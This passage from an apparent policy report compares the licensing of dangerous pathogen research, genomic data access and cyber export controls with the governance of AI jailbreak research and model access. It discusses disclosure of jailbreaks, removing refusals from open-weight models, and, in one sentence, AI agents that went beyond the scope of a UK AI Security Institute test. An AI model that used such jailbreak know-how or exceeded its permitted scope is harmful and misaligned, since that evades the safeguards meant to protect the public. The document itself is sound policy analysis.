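The reference point was already changing during the Fable dispute. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported that the controls ended just as a Chinese model matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks.

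The case for permanent secrecy about cyber jailbreaks is weaker once an attacker can get the same help from a model on his own computer. Hiding an old jailbreak of a hosted model then protects few people, and publishing it would let other researchers learn from it. An embargo could end as soon as the company has fixed the flaw or the jailbreak no longer gives attackers any added capability. A nondisclosure agreement that covers resolved jailbreaks forever would remain in force after both conditions were met.

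A jailbreak's score can fall without the world becoming safer. Log4Shell became less useful to attackers because defenders learned to detect and patch it. When an open-weight model catches up with the jailbroken one, attackers gain a tool and defenders may not have fixed anything, yet the jailbreak scores zero just as it would if they had. Judging releases by their marginal risk has the same weakness.

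Graders also have to decide what counts as available. A criminal gang might be able to afford the chips to run Kimi K3, while a teenager would probably have to rent it from a hosting company. Some open models might help only after someone had trained away their refusals. If graders treat everything downloadable as available to everyone, they will underestimate what a jailbroken chatbot gives an unskilled attacker.

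The scale works less well for jailbreaks of the open models themselves. Anthropic lets graders raise a score when a company has no quick fix, and a company never has one for downloaded copies. Yet the jailbreak gives little to an attacker who can remove the refusals himself. For these models, it would be more useful to grade what the unrestricted version can do, before the developer publishes the weights.

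## How is dangerous biological research licensed?

A student who wants to attack an AI model can download one and start the same day. To test a new antibiotic against anthrax bacteria in the United States, she would have to join an institution that the government has registered to keep the bacteria, pass an FBI records check, and work in a laboratory open to federal inspectors. If she planned to make the bacteria more dangerous, the government would probably refuse to fund her.

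Separate rules cover the pathogen, the laboratory and the experiment.

### Registering institutions and screening people

The rules on holding pathogens began with a 1996 law, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. Congress was worried that disease-causing organisms were too easy to obtain, so it told the health department to list the dangerous ones and regulate their transfer. In 2001, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act. The act made it illegal for a "restricted person" to possess a listed agent, according to a report from the National Academies. Restricted persons include fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes and people in the country unlawfully. A 2002 law then required anyone who keeps a listed agent to register.

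The listed organisms and poisons are called select agents. They include the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the poison ricin, and several pathogens of livestock and crops. The health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, whose report for 2024 describes how an institution gets permission to work with select agents.

The institution first submits a form that lists the agents it wants, everyone who will have access, the work they will do and where they will do it. Inspectors visit to check the information. If the institution meets the requirements, it receives a certificate for those agents and that work. It must normally renew the certificate at least every three years and get approval for any changes. In 2024 the program approved 126 amendments that added a research objective and 551 that modified an existing one.

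Each institution also appoints a "responsible official" to make sure it follows the rules. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires this person to be physically present at the site and to have every registered space inspected once a year. Government inspectors also carried out 196 inspections in 2024.

The FBI checks each person's records for anything that would legally disqualify them as a "restricted person", but it doesn't assess whether they are trustworthy. An approval lasts three years, and 8,902 people had one at the end of 2024. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year and denied 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully.

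Institutions have further duties if they hold "Tier 1" agents, such as anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties. The institution must assess each person's suitability before giving them access, watch for warning signs afterward and put at least three physical barriers around the agent. About half of the 230 registered institutions held Tier 1 agents in 2024.

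A laboratory can't send a select agent to a colleague elsewhere without prior authorization, and it must report any theft, loss or release immediately. In 2024, the program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. "Release" includes a worker's possible exposure inside the laboratory, and none of the releases made anyone ill.

### Biosafety levels

Four biosafety levels set the conditions for the workplace. A laboratory's level depends on the organism and on what the researchers will do with it, since growing a large quantity or creating a fine spray is riskier than examining a sealed sample.

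| Level | Typical organisms | Main conditions | Select agent institutions approved for it, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those not known to make healthy adults ill | Ordinary laboratory hygiene | Not applicable |
| 2 | Moderate hazards, such as salmonella | Restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for work that creates a spray | 65 |
| 3 | Causes of serious disease that can spread through the air, such as tuberculosis | Two sets of doors and air that flows inward | 181 |
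| 4 | Deadly organisms that often have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola | Pressurized suits or sealed cabinets in an isolated area | 8 |

These levels are mostly guidance that funders make binding through their grants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties. The select agent rules are a partial exception. A private company that takes no federal money and works with a pathogen not on the select agent list is mostly outside the system.

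In August 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed extending its safety rules to naturally occurring human pathogens. The current rules cover genetic engineering at institutions it supports. Under the proposal, institutions would have to report any incident at levels 3 and 4, and a narrower set at level 2, such as confirmed or potential infections of laboratory workers (NIH, 2026). Comments closed on October 19, and NIH had not announced a decision by late November.

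### The dispute over the bird flu papers

Registration and biosafety levels don't determine whether an experiment is worth the risk. The select agent program requires specific approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as making an agent resistant to a useful drug, but not for many other ways of making a pathogen more dangerous.

This became a public issue in 2011. Two groups with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so easily. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

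In December 2011 the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its members worried that someone could use the full papers to make the virus. Supporters of publication replied that health officials needed to know the mutations to recognize a dangerous strain in the wild.

Three senior NIH officials, including Anthony Fauci and Francis Collins, defended the research in the *Washington Post* that month. Fauci later argued that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature and that the need to stay ahead of it justified experiments that might appear risky. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson objects that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis before the controversy. He also thinks the *Post* article discouraged other virologists from criticizing work that their main funder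 had endorsed. He has long opposed such experiments, and his second claim is hard to verify, but the first raises a fair question about why the review came so late.

Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012, which lasted about a year. Officials meanwhile looked for a way to give the full papers only to people who needed them, but found none that worked. In March the board examined revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to get an export license before sending his final version to *Science*.

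The board could only advise, and it saw the papers after the researchers had made the viruses. Even a successful redaction would have left the viruses in two laboratories and the main finding in the news. A review before the experiments could have changed or stopped them.

### Reviewing experiments before they start

The U.S. government issued its first policy on dual-use biology in March 2012, during the dispute. It added rules for institutions in 2014 and guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. In May 2024 it combined them into a single policy with two categories of research. The first covered listed agents and certain kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment. The researcher and her institution would assess the risks, and the funding agency would approve a plan to reduce them. The second covered work that could give a pathogen greater pandemic potential,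 which also needed review by a federal department.

That policy was to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Two days later, in its *Implementation Update* notice, NIH dropped the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. But the deadline passed with no new policy, and in September Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology.

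The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came about ten months late and is dated July 20. It sorts research into four groups.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Allowed if an independent body finds that it doesn't belong in the first group |
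| Work in countries "of concern", or by foreign people or institutions "of concern" | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of local oversight |

Research falls into the first group if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and it seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or reviving an extinct one.

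A researcher who applies for a grant must state in writing whether her project belongs in either of the first two groups. If it might, she and a committee of at least five experts at her institution analyze the risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the prohibited group. The independent body should then make its recommendation within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements from researchers who said their projects raised no concern.

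If funded work unexpectedly looks like dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Researchers or institutions that violate the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy is much less restrictive about publication, suggesting that journals consider stricter review of such papers but not requiring them to. It doesn't restrict purely computational research unless an "entity of concern" takes part. Nor does it prohibit privately funded work, although institutions that also receive federal money must report it.

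Scientists disagree about the new rules. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes them and says they would prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the rules could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's summary, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

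The complaint about wording seems justified. One of the seven outcomes is changing which species an agent can infect, and virologists routinely adapt human viruses to mice so they can test vaccines. Whether such a project is prohibited therefore depends on whether it could have significant negative consequences for society, and reviewers may disagree about that. The policy also allows potential gain-of-function research after review but defines the required safety plan as "not a plan" for carrying out such research. The earlier rules relied more on lists, which missed some dangers but made it easier for researchers to tell whether their work was covered.

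Projects that NIH had flagged were still on hold in late 2026. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the pause would last until it had issued guidance and the review body existed. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to write guidance, a deadline that passed on November 17, but another gives them 180 days, until mid-January. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, showed no such guidance from NIH in late November. By then, some researchers had been waiting for well over a year.

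A bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 854, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law, so that a new president could not replace it with an executive order.

### What registration has cost and prevented

The best-known study of whether these laws hindered research is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010). They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws. Research on both grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more organizations working together, so the laws had evidently not driven scientists out of the field.

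However, the same group found that the cost of select agent research had risen two- to fivefold, measured by papers per million dollars of funding, and that the laws had restricted international collaboration, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that a million dollars had funded an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 but only three afterward.

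The rules were probably not the only cause of the drop. Federal spending on biodefense rose steeply after the anthrax letters, and much of that money went to buildings, equipment and vaccine development, which produce few papers at first. A fast-growing field also attracts newcomers who take time to become productive. The study shows that research became more expensive as the rules arrived, but it can't easily separate the effect of the rules from that of the field's rapid growth.

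The number of institutions registered with the Federal Select Agent Program has generally fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, which could mean either that their research had ended or that it was no longer worth the trouble. Registration can be slow. One of the seven new registrations that the program approved in 2024 came from an application made in 2019, though the applicant may have caused some of the delay. The program issues inspection reports faster, taking an average of 19 business days in 2025.

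Federal agencies may add stricter rules of their own, and *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* reports that the Defense Department does. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that such controls could leave society more vulnerable by holding back research on treatments and vaccines, an argument that appears in *Pathogen Security*.

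The benefits are harder to measure. The program reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in regulated laboratories, and no member of the public is known to have become ill. That is a good safety record, but it is little evidence of whether the rules prevent terrorism. Biological attacks were already very rare, so a long period without one would be likely whether or not the rules worked.

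The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at the Army's main biodefense laboratory in Maryland. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case, and a National Research Council review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had worked with anthrax legally for years, and keeping outsiders away would not have stopped him. The suitability checks for Tier 1 agents, introduced in 2012, are meant to catch such people, but they depend on colleagues noticing and reporting a problem.

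Other failures were accidental. In 2014 a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. The following year the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax spores for about a decade to laboratories that expected dead ones. The Army laboratory was registered, but the effectiveness of registration depends on how well institutions know what they have.

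### Research on Schedule I drugs

The United States licenses research on Schedule I drugs in a similar way. These are drugs, such as heroin and LSD, that the government considers to have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. A scientist who wants to study one must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

In her application, the researcher describes her qualifications, the site's security and her research protocol, which states what she will do and how much of the drug she needs. The health department judges whether she is qualified and whether the protocol has scientific merit, while the DEA checks that she can prevent theft. If she later wants to do something the protocol doesn't cover, she has to submit a supplement. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 shortened the process for some studies, including ones with federal funding.

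It makes sense for a health agency to judge the science and a police agency to judge the security, because each knows its own field. In AI companies' access programs, the company usually judges both.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Control in biology | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The government registers the institution | The company approves organizations for special access | None |
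| The FBI checks each person's records | The company may check identity, employer and skills | At most a download form |
| Inspectors visit the laboratory | The company monitors use on its own servers | None on a private computer |
| The program authorizes each transfer | Users never receive the weights | Users can pass the files on, sometimes under license terms |
| Reviewers examine risky projects in advance | The company sets the scope of a bounty or program | A funder or university may ask for a review |
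| A laboratory that leaves must prove it destroyed or transferred its stock | The company closes the account | Nobody can recall the copies |

Custody of a pathogen resembles control of a hosted model. In both cases someone holds the dangerous thing, knows who is using it and can revoke access. A hosted model is easier to control in one respect, because the researcher never takes possession of it.

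Unlike the officials who run the select agent program, a company that approves attacks on its own model has something to lose from the results. Those officials license anthrax research but don't sell anthrax, and they lose nothing if a scientist reports that a laboratory's precautions are poor. In a faithful copy of the biological system, a government or another independent body would decide who qualifies, and the company would have the role of the registered laboratory.

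An open-weight model is more like a published genetic sequence. Once *Nature* and *Science* had printed the bird flu papers, no regulator could limit who read them, and the same is true of weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In both cases the useful time for a review is before publication.

But someone who has a virus's sequence still has to obtain the genetic material, assemble it and grow the virus, which takes equipment and skill. Regulators can intervene at each step. For example, the select agent rules cover genetic material that can produce a listed virus, although *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that they reach only whole genomes. Under NIH guidance from November 2026, federally funded researchers will have to start buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy by July 2027. A downloaded model, by contrast,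 can run as soon as it is on a powerful enough computer.

Model weights are also much easier to copy than pathogens. A thief could grow a pathogen from a tiny sample, but he would have to keep it alive and avoid infecting himself. Weights can be copied exactly, for almost nothing, and sent to thousands of people at once. The original stays where it was, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft. The select agent program can keep track of 230 institutions because there are few reasons to hold Ebola and few places equipped to do so. If people download an open-weight model millions of times a month, a register of everyone with a copy would be out of date before it was finished, and the people most likely to misuse the model would not sign up.

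Biosafety levels exist largely because a laboratory accident can infect a technician and then her neighbors. A jailbreak test on an isolated computer carries no such risk, and many attacks on AI models need no laboratory, so there is much less reason to license the workplace. Biosafety levels are more relevant to AI agents with tools and internet access, like those that went beyond the scope of the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026. A rule could base the isolation required for an agent on what it can do, much as biosafety levels base a laboratory's containment on the organism being studied.

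Biological controls can stop an attacker even after the AI safeguards have failed, because someone who gets instructions for making a pathogen from a model still has to find the materials and do the laboratory work. There is no such physical barrier to using a working cyberattack, which the attacker can launch from the same computer he used to get it.

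## How are sensitive data and cyber tools controlled when they can be copied?

Model weights have more in common with research data and software than with anthrax, because anyone who holds a copy can make another. Governments have still tried to control some data and software. NIH has restricted access to volunteers' genomic records for almost two decades, and in 2013, 41 countries agreed to require export licenses for some hacking tools. Both efforts ran into problems that rules for AI models are likely to face too.

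### Applying for a copy of genomic data

The Human Genome Project released its data without restrictions in 2003. Records from individual volunteers are more sensitive because a genome can reveal disease risks and may identify its owner even without a name attached. According to GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), NIH runs or supports 28 repositories of such records and restricts access to 21 of them.

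A student couldn't apply for the restricted records herself. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026) explains that applicants must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists with their institution's authorization. Her professor would describe the project to one of NIH's data access committees, which would check that it fits what the volunteers agreed to and consider whether it could harm a group of people, for example through discrimination. The professor would need a new application for each project and would have to reapply every year.

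NIH received about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023 and approved around 78% of them. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, a 2019 paper from the University of California, Santa Cruz, reports that straightforward requests take two to three months on average and complicated ones have taken up to six. The university's own lawyers account for some of that time. In a global survey, *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, committee members reported that 57% of their committees received fewer than 10 requests a month and 17% received more than 100.

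NIH also excludes whole countries. In April 2024 it told its committees to reject new requests from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and a year later it barred institutions in those countries from its controlled repositories. Researchers there, almost all of them in China, had made about 7% of the requests in 2023. Committees had approved these at about the same rate as other requests, and none of the violations NIH reported to GAO involved those countries. NIH imposed the ban partly because it didn't have the staff to review so many of these requests carefully. A ban takes little staff time, but it excludes honest researchers and doesn't necessarily stop dishonest ones. In 2024 a researcher in China obtained restricted data by faking an affiliation with an American university.

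Since January 2025, approved researchers have had to attest that the computer systems holding their copies of the data meet a federal security standard with 110 controls. COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) reports that NIH refused to give universities more time, though it lets them deviate from particular controls under some conditions. In October 2025, Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) announced that the university had to pause access to the data until it met the standard.

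The standard also affected researchers who did not need genomic data. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, describes Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville who wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. The study applied the standard to all its data because some of it was genomic, and Lynn's group lost access for two months.

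A draft NIH policy (2025) would require controlled access for 11 types of human data, including personal health data and images of the head, unless volunteers had explicitly agreed to open sharing or the law allowed it. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, objects that the draft treats a person's height and weight like any other protected data, although few NIH-funded datasets are large or sensitive enough to threaten national security. The policy was still under consideration in mid-November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School.

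The draft also defines controlled access, which would require a repository, at a minimum, to review each request in advance, authenticate the person asking, restrict sharing with the six countries and meet a security standard. Registration alone wouldn't count. Meta's download form for Llama falls well short of this, since it sets no security standard for the computer that receives the files.

### What happens to the copies

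Once researchers have downloaded the data, NIH depends mostly on their honesty. It confirmed 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were only failures to cite the database in a paper, but others included compromised servers, research outside the approved project and sharing with unapproved people. Committees imposed penalties in eight cases. Forty is a small number for a system that handles tens of thousands of requests a year, but NIH doesn't proactively audit researchers' security. It hears about problems from annual reports, whistleblowers and researchers who report themselves, so nobody knows how many it misses.

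In a case McIntire describes, Bryan Pesta asked in 2018 for data on about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, said he would study sex differences in brain size. He was working with people who wanted to compare the intelligence of races, and one of them had called the stated topic "a sneaky way" to get the data. Pesta analyzed the records with a graduate student on a home computer. He also uploaded them to a foreign DNA laboratory without NIH's approval.

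NIH started investigating Pesta in September 2019, after the group published a paper. About a year later, while the investigation was still open, NIH approved his request for the ABCD Study's data on more than 11,000 other children. In 2021 it suspended his access for three years, its harshest penalty until then. Pesta denies misleading NIH. He said he had destroyed the data but couldn't rule out that the graduate student had kept a copy. The group has used the children's data in at least 16 papers.

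Pesta was eligible for the data, but his collaborators were not. The committee's review of his purpose didn't help much, since it could only assess the purpose he gave. An AI company that approves a university laboratory also risks ineligible people using the access, because it can check who applied more easily than who ends up using it.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* (2026), by two specialists in research ethics, says repositories should assume that some applicants will act in bad faith. It recommends that repositories verify identities, audit users and adopt technical safeguards that make copying harder. Identity checks and audits would also work for gated model weights if a developer had the staff for them. Technical safeguards against copying are much harder to apply once a researcher has the weights on her own machine.

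### Working inside a secure environment

A repository can avoid sending out copies by having researchers work with the data where it is stored. All of Us, an NIH program that aims to enroll at least a million Americans, requires researchers to analyze its records on a cloud platform. The platform alerts staff when someone moves a large amount of data, and the program conducts random audits. Researchers may not publish findings that correspond to fewer than 20 participants, which makes it harder to identify anyone from a paper.

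The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is stricter with the restricted genomic data from its national health survey. Researchers must work at a secure site, and the agency won't release results that contain records of individuals or go beyond the approved question. It approved only 12 requests for these data between fiscal year 2018 and GAO's report. Low demand may explain the small number as much as the inconvenience does, but we can learn little from a system this small about how to supervise thousands of people.

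Data kept on a central platform can still be taken out. The health department's inspector general audited All of Us and, according to FedScoop, found that NIH had not ensured that the organization running its data center limited access appropriately. The program had a rule against taking data out but no adequate means of preventing it, and Digital Health Insights reports that the auditors recommended a control to prevent downloads of restricted data.

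UK Biobank, which holds health data on about half a million British volunteers, had a similar weakness. Starting in 2012, it let approved researchers download records. It opened a cloud platform in 2020 and made it the default for nearly everyone in mid-2024. In April 2026 it found three listings on a Chinese consumer website offering its participants' data for sale. The records carried no names or addresses, and UK Biobank (2026) believes nobody bought them.

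In at least two of the three cases, the person responsible wasn't registered on the project and had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank believes everyone involved altered the data before exporting it. The platform restricted downloads of participants' records, but researchers could still download the results of their analyses, and nobody checked what was in those files.

UK Biobank closed the platform until it could check everything researchers take out, by hand at first and with an automated system planned for early 2027. The closure also interrupted the work of honest researchers, and it did not affect copies downloaded in earlier years. UK Biobank now wants to trace those copies, have them deleted, and confirm the deletions with audits.

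| | Copy sent to the researcher | Researcher works on the holder's system |
|---|---|---|
| What the data holder can see | What the researcher reports | Logins, analyses and exports, if it looks |
| When access ends | The researcher promises to delete the copy | The holder closes the account |
| How it has failed | Pesta shared NIH data with people who had no approval | Outsiders used colleagues' accounts at UK Biobank and exported records |
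| Closest arrangement in AI | Gated weights | A hosted model, or a sandbox that gives deeper access |

An AI company that built a sandbox for outside researchers would need the same kind of output check. One part of the job would be easier, because the weights of a large model can fill more than a terabyte, and a simple cap on exports would stop anyone from taking them all at once. But a set of activations from which someone could reconstruct part of a model is much harder for a reviewer to recognize than a table with one row per patient. The reviewer would also have to recognize a working jailbreak, which may be a few lines of text. A researcher could memorize those lines and get around any export limit, so the company would also need an agreement with researchers about disclosure.

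### Data that could train a dangerous model

Genomic privacy rules protect the people who gave the data. Pathogen data create a different risk, because they could help train an AI model to predict which changes would make a virus spread more easily. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) and a related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose restricting access to such data before anyone trains a model on them.

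One proposal would create five Biosecurity Data Levels, named after the biosafety levels for laboratories. Each type of data would be assigned to a level based on how much it is expected to add to a model's dangerous abilities, and each level would have its own technical restrictions. Most data would stay open. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which introduces an interview with a co-author of the proposal, puts the restricted share at about 1%.

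There is some evidence that leaving out dangerous data works. Evo and ESM, two families of biological AI models, were trained without data such as the DNA sequences of viruses that infect humans. According to The Cognitive Revolution, this made them much worse at dangerous tasks but preserved their useful abilities. For an open-weight model, this is a better safeguard than a trained refusal because the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover. However, someone could fine-tune the model on the missing sequences if they were easy to download. Many are available from GenBank, an open NIH database that has collected DNA sequences since 1982 and covers more than 581,000 named organisms. Data levels would therefore be most useful for new and unusually informative measurements that nobody has published yet.

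The researchers reported to support the proposal may not have endorsed its five specific levels. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but the abstract of the *Science* paper says only that they endorsed "an entreaty" about the use of biological AI.

Restrictions on new data could also slow the response to an outbreak. A University of Virginia researcher raises this concern in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal. In January 2020 scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and vaccine developers started work within days. An approval process that took two or three months, like the one for cancer genomes, would have been disastrous. A workable system would need an emergency procedure and someone with the authority to start it before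 anyone knows how serious the outbreak is.

Other proposals would manage access to the biological models themselves. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) to sort tools by risk and set criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify that status. NTI says managed access would also let someone oversee how people use a tool. Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for cyber work, this approach depends on users reaching the tool through its provider.

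Managed access can also make sharing easier. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a proposal from an engineering biology research consortium, Judd (2026) complains that American biological data sit in separate collections that don't work together. A common system could open some of these collections to researchers who can't use them now.

| Measure | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
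| Biosecurity Data Levels | Pathogen data, in five tiers | Proposal |
| NTI's managed access framework | Biological AI tools, by risk | Proposal |
| Judd's managed access framework | US biological data generally | Proposal |
| NIH's draft controlled-access policy | Human data only | Under consideration |
| Leaving human viruses out of training data | Some biological models | Voluntary practice of some developers |

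No government appears to have adopted the data levels or NTI's framework. NIH's draft wouldn't substitute for either, because it doesn't apply to data from viruses or other nonhuman sources.

### How a rule against spyware caught defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among governments to coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the controls into its own law. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items, mainly to limit sales of commercial spyware such as FinFisher, which governments had used to watch dissidents.

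The text defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracted or changed data or made a program run outside instructions. Members controlled the systems used to generate, operate or deliver this software, and the "technology" for developing it, which includes technical information, but they didn't directly control the software itself.

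Defenders need the same information. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes a small exploit to prove that the flaw is real, and the exploit may well make the program run instructions supplied from outside. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* notes that the control on technology would have covered such exploits and the tools that generate them automatically. Security companies complained that the definition also described their products, which hook into other software and change its code. Just Security had warned that the wording didn't clearly separate FinFisher from vulnerability information or even automatic updaters.

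The controls restricted private reporting, the first step in coordinated disclosure, more than they restricted publication. Suppose the hospital's analyst found a flaw in a scanner made by a German company. To report it, she would send the company an explanation of how to exploit it, which could count as exporting controlled technology. She might then have to wait for a license while the scanner stayed vulnerable. But the rules exempted published information, so she could have posted the same explanation online without a license.

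The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* describes a large number of comments, many warning that the broad language would discourage legitimate vulnerability research. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015) adds that experts expected the proposal to stifle the cross-border exchanges defenders rely on. The department withdrew the proposal, and the US government returned to the other members to renegotiate the text.

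### The repair, and an exemption for AI research

In December 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on new wording that exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means telling the people responsible for fixing a flaw, or for coordinating the fix, about it or working with them on it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The members also excluded ordinary software updates and replaced the broad reference to "operating" intrusion software with "command and control".

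Security researchers helped write this. Katie Moussouris, who criticized the Fable 5 shutdown, worked on the changes with the American delegation and explained in The Hill that they were meant to avoid disrupting the defense of the internet. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the result. The wording had taken four years to fix, and the United States didn't put its own controls into effect until March 2022.

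The American rule added an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets people send controlled cybersecurity items to most countries without a license. It excludes embargoed countries such as Iran and tightly limits exports to government users in some others, including China. The exception also doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered exporters' questions about the new categories in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022).

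Unlike the companies' access programs, the Wassenaar exemptions don't require a credential. They depend on what a person is doing and whom she is telling, so an independent researcher has the same protection as a large security firm. A similar exemption for AI safety research could let anyone send a jailbreak to the companies whose models it affects, or to a body that coordinates fixes, even if a nondisclosure agreement or an export restriction would otherwise forbid it. During the Fable 5 shutdown, an exemption for incident response might have let Anthropic's foreign employees keep working on the problem.

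The Wassenaar wording protects the exchange of information about a flaw, but a student who attacks a hosted model can get into trouble before she has anything to report. An AI exemption would therefore have to cover the test as well, at least when she attacks the model's safeguards and leaves other people's systems alone.

The wording also assumes that somebody can fix the flaw, but nobody can fix it in downloaded copies of an open-weight model. An exemption for AI research should also let the student warn the companies that host or build on the model. Sharing a modified model with a colleague who wants to repeat her experiment would need a separate provision, because he isn't responsible for fixing anything. That provision could use the American exception's condition about what the exporter knows. It would then cover her if she sent the model to a colleague whose plans she understands, but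 not if she posted it for strangers.

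## How would combined rules sort real research projects?

A model's license governs one part of a research project, while a provider's terms or a nondisclosure agreement may govern others. No regulator appears to have combined these rules, but three published frameworks offer ideas for combining them. Toh and Jain sort AI systems by how much harm they could do. Charnock and colleagues base the level of access on what an evaluator wants to find out, and Brundage and colleagues take a similar approach to audits of whole companies.

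### A tier for every system

Toh and Jain's scheme has three tiers.

| Tier | Meant for | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2, AI for Exploration | Research, development and experiments | Identified users, on stricter terms as capability rises | Open or gated |
| 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems and the highest-stakes work | Vetted organizations, with full records of use | Not publicly downloadable |

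A system's tier depends on four axes:

- Capability covers training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities. The tests should count most at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
- Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed.
- Domain is about the consequences of failure, which are greater in biological design or critical infrastructure than in most other fields.
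- Use and safety covers what the developer offers the system for and how well its safeguards have held up.

Each axis indicates a tier, and the system gets the highest of the four:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a company offers researchers a model for biological design. Its general capability and declared use both indicate Tier 2. Its autonomy indicates Tier 1, because it only answers prompts, but its domain indicates Tier 3. The model goes into Tier 3, the highest of the four ratings, although their average is 2. This rule would suit a model like gpt-oss-120b, which knew more biology than its general ability suggested.

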